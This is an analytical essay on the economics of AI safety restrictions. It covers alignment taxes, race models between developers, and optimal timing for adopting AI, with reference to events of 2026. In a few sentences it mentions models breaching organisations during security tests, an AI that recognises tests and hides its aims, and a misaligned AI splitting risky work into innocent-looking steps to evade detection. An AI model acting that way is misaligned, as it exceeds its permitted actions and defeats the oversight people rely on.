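Anthropic did slow down that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic hadn't announced that any of its models was highly capable as the policy defines it, so these pauses appear to have been voluntary. They were limited, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after reporting them.

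Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A coordinated slowdown might gain an extra year or two to make AI safe. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

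Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already held back one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

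President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported in September. But on 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. A few days earlier, the US government had announced regular talks with China on superintelligence and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

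The companies thus agreed to the measures that cost them least. Auditors and evaluators add to K, the direct cost of safety, but if all six companies pay for them, none gains an advantage over the others. The large costs would come from limiting the pace of development, and none of the commitments does that. The accord also doesn't bind developers in other countries.

A slowdown costs much less if every developer takes part. At a discount rate of 5%, delaying all of AI's future benefits by two years would cut their present value by about 9%, and no developer would lose customers to another because all would be equally late. But in 2026 each version of Claude Mythos was the latest for only 9 to 12 weeks, so a company that stopped alone for two years might come back about 9 to 12 versions behind, with few customers left.

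### Performance, cost and date

Even a mild restriction can eliminate a company's profit if a rival sells the same product without it. Suppose a service costs 40 to provide, and customers value it at 100 without a restriction and 90 with one. A company with no competitors could charge up to 90 and earn 50, compared with 60 if it removed the restriction. But if a rival sells the unrestricted service for 45, its customers are 55 better off. To match that, the restricted company would have to charge 35, less than the 40 it spends providing the service.

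In real markets, however, customers can't always switch easily, and most people never ask for anything that a content filter blocks. The company in the example might lose only the customers who want what its filter blocks.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways a safer AI can lose. It may do the work less well (performance), cost more to build or run (cost), or arrive too late (date). Content filters and autonomy limits mostly reduce performance, monitoring raises cost, and pace limits affect the date. These correspond roughly to Leike's three alignment taxes, but Kokotajlo adds that how much each matters depends on the kind of race.

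In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first gains control of the future. A rival whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, would be a serious risk in such a race. In another scenario, AI takes over the economy gradually across several decades. A delay of 100 days hardly matters, but small differences in cost and performance accumulate, and developers who cut corners slowly push out those who don't. Kokotajlo suggests hoping for a pace in between, with enough time to align AI but not enough for every sacrifice of safety to pay off.

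For AI products in 2026, the release date mattered less than in the first scenario but more than in the second. OpenAI held back a model for several weeks and remained one of the market leaders, but few companies could have released a year late and stayed competitive.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a leading company can restrict its own models. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The gap was about 12 points. Earlier that month the leading models scored 53, less than 7 points above Xiaomi's score, so the gap can change a good deal within weeks.

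These points don't translate directly into months or money. Still, if a restriction makes a leading model worse than an open one at some task, customers with that task have a reason to switch to the open model, whose safeguards they can remove. The developer then loses the sale without reducing the danger. As open models gain an ability, a developer has to loosen its restrictions on that ability or accept that they protect very little. Restrictions on abilities that no open model has yet are more useful, but only until one catches up.

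### Deploying at a loss

A race can also push developers to release an AI that they expect to do more harm than good, even to themselves. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, which he calls "sovereign agents", so they resemble countries more than companies. Each can pay I to deploy AGI. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces a prize worth V, of which the loser of the race gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

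Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players bear the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. It is better to lead whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D appears nowhere in that formula. A worse catastrophe does nothing to discourage a player who expects the rival to deploy anyway. But the leader makes a profit only if V is above

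(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy first.

Suppose I = 10, D = 200, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the winner takes everything. Leading is better than following once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but leading is profitable only above 62.5. If the AGI is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so deploying first is less bad. Raising D widens the suicide region because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first unchanged.

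A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and wait until V reached 112.5. So in this example, deploying AGI is privately but not socially justified over a wide range of values of V.

The incentive to deploy first grows if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose one player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. Its threshold for deploying first then falls from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified speed in roughly this way. Here a larger D does affect the race, but it makes the player who fears catastrophe most go faster.

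Tan proposes changing the payoffs by penalizing a leader whose AGI turns out to be misaligned. In the example, a penalty of 400, twice D, would raise the first threshold to the planner's 112.5. Nobody could collect that penalty after a catastrophe, so Tan would make developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty in his formula applies only if the AGI is misaligned, which has a 20% chance here, so a deposit of 80 would have the same effect if developers lost it for any uncertified deployment. That is still eight times the cost of building the AGI, and Tan accepts that no one could deposit enough to cover the ruin of the world. He expects smaller deposits to help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

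The other proposal is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed about 44% of it, the first threshold would again rise to 112.5, because losing would be less bad. Sharing doesn't destroy any of the AGI's value. It weakens the winner's private case for racing, and the social case improves because neither player has to rush. Letting the players check each other's progress would also calm the race at first, by showing each that its rival wasn't close. Near the end, the checks could set off a sprint if the player behind saw that it was about to lose, so Tan would combine them with sharing.

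The model depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. That may be true for countries if AGI brings military dominance, but it doesn't describe the AI companies of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had very large sales. In Tan's formula, the pressure to deploy first disappears as the loser's share approaches half. Companies may still fear that AGI will end this balance, and their current sales don't indicate whether it will.

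Tan also predicts that the race won't slow after "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to end it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after incidents involving their own models, which counts against the prediction. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the agreements that followed didn't limit anyone's pace.

### Why rivals might wait

In Tan's model, a player compares leading with following, on the assumption that one of the two players is certain to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. Carlsmith questions the same assumption in other accounts, which treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

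He gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. When the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But suppose the chance would be only 10% if both went slowly. When the other country is going slowly, rushing to win adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you have a strong reason to go slowly too. Each side then wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

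Tan's payoffs contain both games. With the numbers from the earlier example, and an even chance of being first if both players race, a player's best choice depends on the value of the AGI:

| Value of the AGI | If the rival waits | If the rival races | Worth deploying for the two together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait | Wait | No |
| 12.5 to 62.5 | Wait | Race | No |
| 62.5 to 112.5 | Race | Race | No |
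| Above 112.5 | Race | Race | Yes |

The second row, the suicide region, is a stag hunt. Two players who trusted each other to wait would both wait, even without penalties or prize-sharing. The third row is a prisoner's dilemma, where trust isn't enough because racing is the better choice even against a rival who waits. A more valuable AGI can move the players from the second row into the third, so large expected economic gains strengthen the case for building AGI but also make voluntary restraint harder.

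Time spent on safety has the opposite effect. If a pause raised the chance of alignment from 80% to 95%, the value above which the two players together would gain from deploying the AGI would fall from 112.5 to about 32. Deploying an AGI worth 40 would then be a net gain for them instead of a net loss.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

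They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance. A rival could sabotage the data centres or steal the winning model, since AI companies can't yet keep out the best state hackers. The lead might also be too small to matter. Racing alone then has no higher payoff than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

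That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with these payoffs racing does better than restraint if the rival races and equally well if the rival holds back. The payoffs only rank the outcomes and don't show how much better one is than another, but a tie is a poor reason to trust a rival. Their case depends more on their other argument, that a country's choice influences its rival's. Racing convinces the rival that it has to race too, while restraint leaves room for agreements, inspections and penalties for cheating. They wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the many advanced models that anyone could download.

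Carlsmith sees limits to his own argument, because a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does and won't want an agreement either. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, but he has more hope for it than for agreements between countries, because governments already make competing companies follow common safety rules in aviation and nuclear power. He also worries that enforcing agreements between countries could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states.

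Anthropic's new promise is close to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. He thinks restraint should look more like a scaling policy than a single long pause. It would set standards for each new level of capability and include a way to approve systems that meet them. He would also let the standards change if developers outside the arrangement were catching up. That is a reasonable response to competition, but it gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone's safety.

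### A safety tax that rises and falls

Cooperation would be easier to sustain if developers needed it only for a limited time. Premise 3 suggests that the need for restriction will keep growing, but the history of other technologies is mixed. Engineers solved some safety problems once and then applied the solution cheaply. Error-correcting codes protect any message against noise, and fire-resistant materials work in large buildings as well as small ones. In computer security, however, each advance gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep working.

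The safety tax can be drawn as a curve that shows how it changes as a technology becomes more capable. One simple way is to compare all the money developers have spent on capability so far with the amount they would need to have spent on safety:

| Spending on capability so far | Spending needed on safety so far | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

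These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Early systems are too weak to do much harm. Later ones become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them safe cheaply, so developers must use crude and expensive measures. Once researchers understand the problem, they find better solutions and then make them cheaper. For AI, the cost of safety might peak with the first somewhat superintelligent systems, which could be hard to control with today's methods. Even more advanced and trustworthy systems might then do much of the safety work themselves.

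In the table, the total needed for safety keeps rising with capability, consistent with premise 3, but after the peak it falls as a share of spending. The objection's final step could then be true for a period and false afterwards. An AI at the peak might be worth less than the one before it, and a much more capable later AI might be worth far more than either.

Competition makes the peak of the tax especially important. Developers willing to accept a tax of up to 15% could operate safely in the first and last rows of the table but not in the middle one, a problem that averaging the tax over the whole period would hide. They might need an agreement or a law only while the tax is above 15%, and if that period is short, a slowdown of a year or two could be enough. If the tax never falls, they would need the agreement permanently.

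No developer can make a system completely safe, so a single curve is a simplification. A fuller picture has several curves, each showing the tax needed to keep risk below a certain level. At some level of capability, for example, a tax of 5% might keep the chance of catastrophe below 10%, while keeping it below 1% might take a tax of 40%. Anyone who knew these curves could work out from a company's spending how much risk it accepted. When engineers understand a danger well, the curves lie close together, and a little extra spending makes a system much safer. For AI they are probably far apart, because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is.

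The evidence from 2026 fits more than one curve for the safety tax. Anthropic loosened several of its filters as its models improved, which looks like a tax that peaked at a low level and then fell. But OpenAI tightened its limits on security work with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic expected its later safeguards to be much harder than its earlier ones, which fits a tax that is still rising. Different dangers may have different curves, so the tax for preventing misuse in biology could fall while the tax for preventing loss of control was still rising. These curves measure spending on safety work, but lost usefulness can cost a developer much more.

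### Saving the expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Developers can also lower the tax by not paying it on everything. One proposal from 2026 would use very expensive, very safe AI systems only for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, and ordinary systems for the rest. If a share p of tasks costs k times as much as usual, the average cost per task is

1 + p(k − 1)

times what it was. With 1% of tasks costing 20 times as much, the average rises to 1.19. Applying the same safeguards to every task would raise it to 20. Even a hundredfold cost on one task in a thousand adds only about 10%.

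The extra money could pay for several independent AIs to check each step, or for a slower model that developers have built to be easy to understand and have examined more thoroughly. Some tasks obviously need this, such as training the next frontier model. Companies can also arrange their work to keep the danger in a few places. For instance, most employees can't move money out of their firm's bank account and have to ask one of the few who can. Some customers might choose the expensive system even if no rule required it. A bank moving its central database, for example, could lose more from a mistake than it would save by using a cheap agent.

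An increase of 19% is similar to one OpenAI accepted when its new monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A 19% increase could still be too much where rivals compete mainly on cost, but a 20-fold increase would be too much in any market.

The saving depends on knowing which tasks are risky. A system that recognised 95% of the risky tasks but wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones would send about 5.9% of all tasks for expensive treatment, and the average cost would be 2.12 instead of 1.19. Nearly all of the extra money would go on harmless work, as with the false alarms in Fable 5's filter. The missed tasks are more worrying, because one risky task in 20 would get only the ordinary safeguards. A person with bad intentions could try to evade detection by splitting a dangerous project into steps that each looked innocent. A misaligned AI might do the same, and it could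 also cause harm during a task nobody had considered risky.

The formula also measures cost in money, but the scarce resource may be time. If an AI does 100 tasks one after another and each takes a minute, the project takes 100 minutes. If one of those tasks is risky and takes 20 minutes because people have to check it, the project takes 119 minutes. When the AI becomes ten times faster but the people don't, the project takes about 30 minutes instead of 10. The delay rises from 19% to about 200%, although the share of risky tasks hasn't changed. If the rest of the economy can't do without the risky tasks, a small share of restricted tasks can hold back total output in the same way.

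AI research is the hardest case because it is among the tasks that most need expensive safeguards, and it also determines which developer is ahead. A developer that applied those safeguards only to AI research, leaving 99% of its work untouched, could still fall behind a rival that didn't apply them.

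## Economic models of adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Competition can push companies to restrict AI less than they think wise. A government that could set the pace for everyone would instead have to decide how quickly society should adopt a technology that is probably very valuable but might turn out to be disastrous. Economists who model this decision treat restriction mainly as a delay that gives society time to learn.

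### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose an AI would produce a benefit of 100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 3%, this stream is worth about 3,333 today. If society postpones it by two years, it loses the first two years of benefits, which are worth 191 today, or about 6% of the total.

The same loss of 191 from a two-year delay is a much larger share of a temporary benefit. If the AI gives a country a lead over its rivals that will end in five years whether or not adoption is delayed, the whole benefit is worth 458, and the delay removes 42% of it.

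The loss from delay also depends on how fast the benefit grows. Suppose the benefit starts at 100 and grows by 2.5% a year, close to the discount rate, so that it is worth 20,000 today. If the technology keeps improving while society waits, a two-year delay again loses only the first two payments, or about 1% of the total. If the delay also stops the technology from improving, everything arrives two years late and the loss is still about 6%, but that is now more than 1,100. Delaying the use of an existing AI is like the 1% case, and pausing training is like the 6% case.

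These sums also assume that everyone who would have benefited from faster adoption will still be alive when the benefit arrives, but some will die first and receive none of it.

### Adopting while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will eventually damage the sectors using it, and some of them won't be able to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

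If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the model needs these quantities:

- Q_O and Q_N are a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at rates g_O and g_N.
- ρ is the discount rate.
- μ is the probability, on present evidence, that the new technology is dangerous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous.
- η is the chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back.
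- d is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N, so the damage grows as the technology improves.

Society should adopt the new technology in a sector only if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which is the old technology's output, lost forever, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into its present value.

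Suppose a sector produces 100 with the old technology and 150 with the new one, and a disaster would do damage worth three times the new technology's output. The other numbers come from Acemoglu and Lensman's example: ρ is 4%, g_O is 2%, g_N is 2.6%, μ is 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. Being trapped with the new technology after a disaster would cost about 26,400, and the chance of this happening this year is 0.5%, so the expected loss is 132. The gain from switching is only 50, so society should wait. Once μ has fallen to 5%, the expected loss is 33, and society should switch.

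In the model, each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so μ, the probability that it is dangerous, falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage meet the condition for adoption early and the most dangerous sectors meet it last, so the best policy is to adopt gradually. If every sector switched at once and the technology proved dangerous, half of the economy would be stuck with it.

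### Why faster progress can justify a longer wait

If the new technology in the example grew at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, being trapped would cause a loss of 155,000, and the expected loss would be 775 instead of 132. Even if μ fell to 5%, the expected loss would be 194, so society should keep waiting. When a technology improves faster, the damage it does also grows faster. When growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so waiting a little longer sacrifices only a small part of it.

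Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. They assume that damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors, and that the two technologies are equally good at the start. Their formula gives these paths, provided that no disaster happens:

| Years since the start | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it if it grows at 2.6% | Sectors that should use it if it grows at 3.8% |
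|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at first because it overtakes the old one sooner, but after that caution holds it back.

The model supports only the claim that society should use the faster, more capable technology later. This resembles step 5 of the objection but does not support it, since step 5 says that the economic case for an AI weakens as it becomes more capable. Even if nobody used the faster technology until year 59, its expected output from then on would be worth about 360 times the economy's present yearly output, after allowing for a chance of nearly one in five that a disaster had already ruled it out. The slower technology would be worth only 71 times present yearly output, even if everyone used it immediately and it were perfectly safe.

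The very long delays depend on assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from using it early. If it started twice as good, the formula implies that about a quarter of sectors would adopt the slower-growing version immediately and all of them would within 23 years.

The link between faster growth and slower adoption also depends on how damage is modelled. In the paper's online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage is fixed in size instead of growing with the technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces. They argue that growing damage describes AI better, since a model that writes more convincingly also produces more convincing disinformation. That is plausible for misuse of a general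 skill, but much less so for a routine error in a billing system.

The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. It therefore can't describe the economy in Cunningham's forecast, which doubles every year.

### Why firms switch too soon

A private firm makes the same calculation as society but counts only the damage it suffers. If the firm in the example would bear damage of 1.73 times output instead of the full 3 times, its expected loss is 64 instead of 132. At these levels of output, the firm switches once the chance of danger is below about 16%, whereas society would want it to wait until the chance is below 8%.

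Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by assuming that firms bear the square root of the social damage. By their formula, firms would then finish adopting the slower technology in about 30 years instead of 43, and the faster one in about 40 years instead of 59.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company, so one of the most dangerous sectors might adopt first. The government can correct the timing by taxing use of the technology in each sector at a separate rate, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. In the example, that tax would be about 68 a year. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption everywhere but can't change the order.

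Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and letting other sectors decide whether to adopt it. They note that the European Union's AI Act similarly sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. Such a ban gives up much less of the technology's benefit than a general pause, but it requires the government to know which uses are dangerous. The loss is larger if the dangerous sectors are bottlenecks for the rest of the economy. The model doesn't capture this because it adds up sectors' outputs, so restricting a tenth of them never removes much more than a tenth of the benefit.

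### Whether waiting teaches anything

In this model, a disaster is equally likely whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so slow adoption only reduces the number of sectors that get trapped. That is a reasonable assumption for chatbots in schools but a poor one for loss of control, because a misaligned superintelligence in one laboratory could harm sectors that had never adopted it. A slow rollout protects against that danger only if it also slows the building of the system or gives researchers time to make it safe.

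Regulating AI alone may not reduce its potential harms, as Gans (2024) notes in a paper on how fast to adopt AI. Disinformation, for example, also depends on the social media companies that spread it.

The assumption about learning is even more questionable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, no sector should use the slower technology for about the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 9% over that time. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which is true if laboratories are testing the technology or criminals are already using it. But if nobody is using it, a year without harm is very weak evidence that it is safe. They acknowledge that society might learn more from early adoption, or that early adoption might raise the risk, and that either would change the best path. If people learn about the danger mainly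 through use, the best policy is probably a small early trial in sectors where mistakes do little harm, rather than a long wait followed by rapid adoption.

A year without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous AI is unlikely to cause a visible one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is dangerous. If a dangerous AI has a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, a year without one reduces the chance of danger to 11%. If it has only a 5% chance of causing one, the chance of danger falls only to 19%. An AI that recognises tests and hides its aims is closer to the second case. Evidence about one AI system may also be weak evidence about its successor, so a developer that releases a new system every few months may never accumulate the decades of incident-free experience that the economic model relies on.

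Society can gain from making adoption easier to undo, even if it learns nothing new about the technology. In a Project Syndicate column, Gans (2024) argues for institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption more reversible. In the example, reducing the chance of being trapped from 50% to 10% would cut the expected loss from 132 to 26, and society could switch immediately. A hospital might achieve this by keeping its old system running and its staff trained to use it. That costs money every year but, unlike a ban, preserves the new technology's benefits.

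### Growth against a chance of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra unit of output is equally valuable no matter how rich people already are. Charles Jones, who made the argument about weak links, drops that assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

In his simpler model, using AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk occur at once. Society should keep using the AI until

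v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In terms of the utility function u, which measures how much people benefit from consumption, v(c) is u(c)/(u′(c)c). A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. AI is therefore worth using today only if g is more than six times δ.

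As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life is worth more. They should therefore become less willing to gamble, and eventually stop. How soon depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich the person is. If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, Jones finds:

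| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g is only five times δ, and society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. The model therefore isn't a basis for deciding whether to stop, but it shows that a one-percentage-point error in the estimated risk could reverse the answer.

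Under the stopping rule, a restriction strengthens the social case for AI if it removes a larger share of the risk than of the growth. Suppose a restriction reduces growth from 10% to 8% and the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. The ratio of growth to risk rises from 5 to 16. With γ at 2, an AI that wasn't worth using at all becomes worth using for about 11 years, in which time consumption would rise to 2.4 times its present level. But a restriction that halved both growth and risk would leave the ratio at 5, and the AI still wouldn't be worth using.

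Step 5 can be true under the same rule. Suppose a weaker AI offers growth of 5% at a yearly risk of 0.5%, while a stronger one offers 10% at a risk of 2%. The ratio of growth to risk is 10 for the weaker AI and 5 for the stronger one. Society should then use the weaker AI but not the stronger one, even though the stronger one would make people richer twice as fast.

People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would accept the AI with a 2% yearly risk, which an average American should reject. A global decision to restrict AI would therefore require the largest sacrifice from the people with the most to gain from growth, although they would also die in a catastrophe.

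### Longer lives

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble taken when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
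| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy it. Much lower mortality justifies a far larger risk, because medicine adds the same thing extinction would take away, years of life, and so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

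The type of benefit that a restriction removes is therefore crucial. With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions, welfare is proportional to

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and g is growth. Without AI this equals 325. It rises to 458 if AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate. If AI only halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, welfare would be 438, so society would keep about 85% of the gain. If AI brought the growth but not the longer lives, welfare would be 342, and society would keep only about 13%.

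On this measure, confining an AI to medicine would sacrifice little of its value, while blocking only medical research would sacrifice a great deal. That is a serious problem for safety policy, since biology is one of the subjects that developers most want to restrict. However, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The formula starts this gain immediately, although clinical trials and slow adoption could delay it for decades.

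Caring more about the distant future can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, a lower discount rate makes extinction worse by comparison, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91% is partly due to population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he gets a limit of 50%.

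All these limits assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones recognises that many people consider the chance of extinction much worse, and those people should accept less risk than his tables allow. He also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer if society waits. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, reported in August 2025 that a pause was optimal in some cases.

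### How much safety is worth buying

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk instead of giving up the technology. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

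In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if people place no value on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. That is more than double the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, so AI companies couldn't pay it out of their revenue. Spending that much on safety could still be worthwhile for the public, because most of the people it would save don't own shares in the companies. A safety cost can therefore eliminate the private case for building AI while leaving the social case intact.

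How much spending is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk. If spending 5% of GDP is barely worthwhile when it eliminates a 1% risk, then spending only 1% of GDP is worthwhile when it removes a fifth of that risk. Nobody has reliable estimates of how much risk another billion dollars of alignment research would remove. A shortage of researchers who can do the work might also limit what more funding can achieve.

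### The people who die while society waits

Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 124 million over a two-year delay, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them by developing treatments for disease and ageing.

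In his simplest calculation, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch is worthwhile whenever x is below 97%. With a much more modest gain of 20 years, the limit would still be 33%.

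That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes AI becomes safer over time, waiting is often better, but usually for only a few years. He finds that the longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the best delay, and a better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it.

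As a rough example, suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its remaining level each year. Suppose also that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves them 40 years on average. Waiting the first year reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but 2.5% of people die before a launch that had an even chance of saving them, a loss of 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better that year. The yearly gain and loss are equal when the risk has fallen to 20%, after nearly nine years.

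The answer depends heavily on the death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, much less than 2.5%, because many of the deaths that determine today's life expectancy are decades away. At the lower rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7%, which would take nearly 19 years. The wait would be shorter if the model included the rise in death rates as people age, but a constant rate of 2.5% still overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

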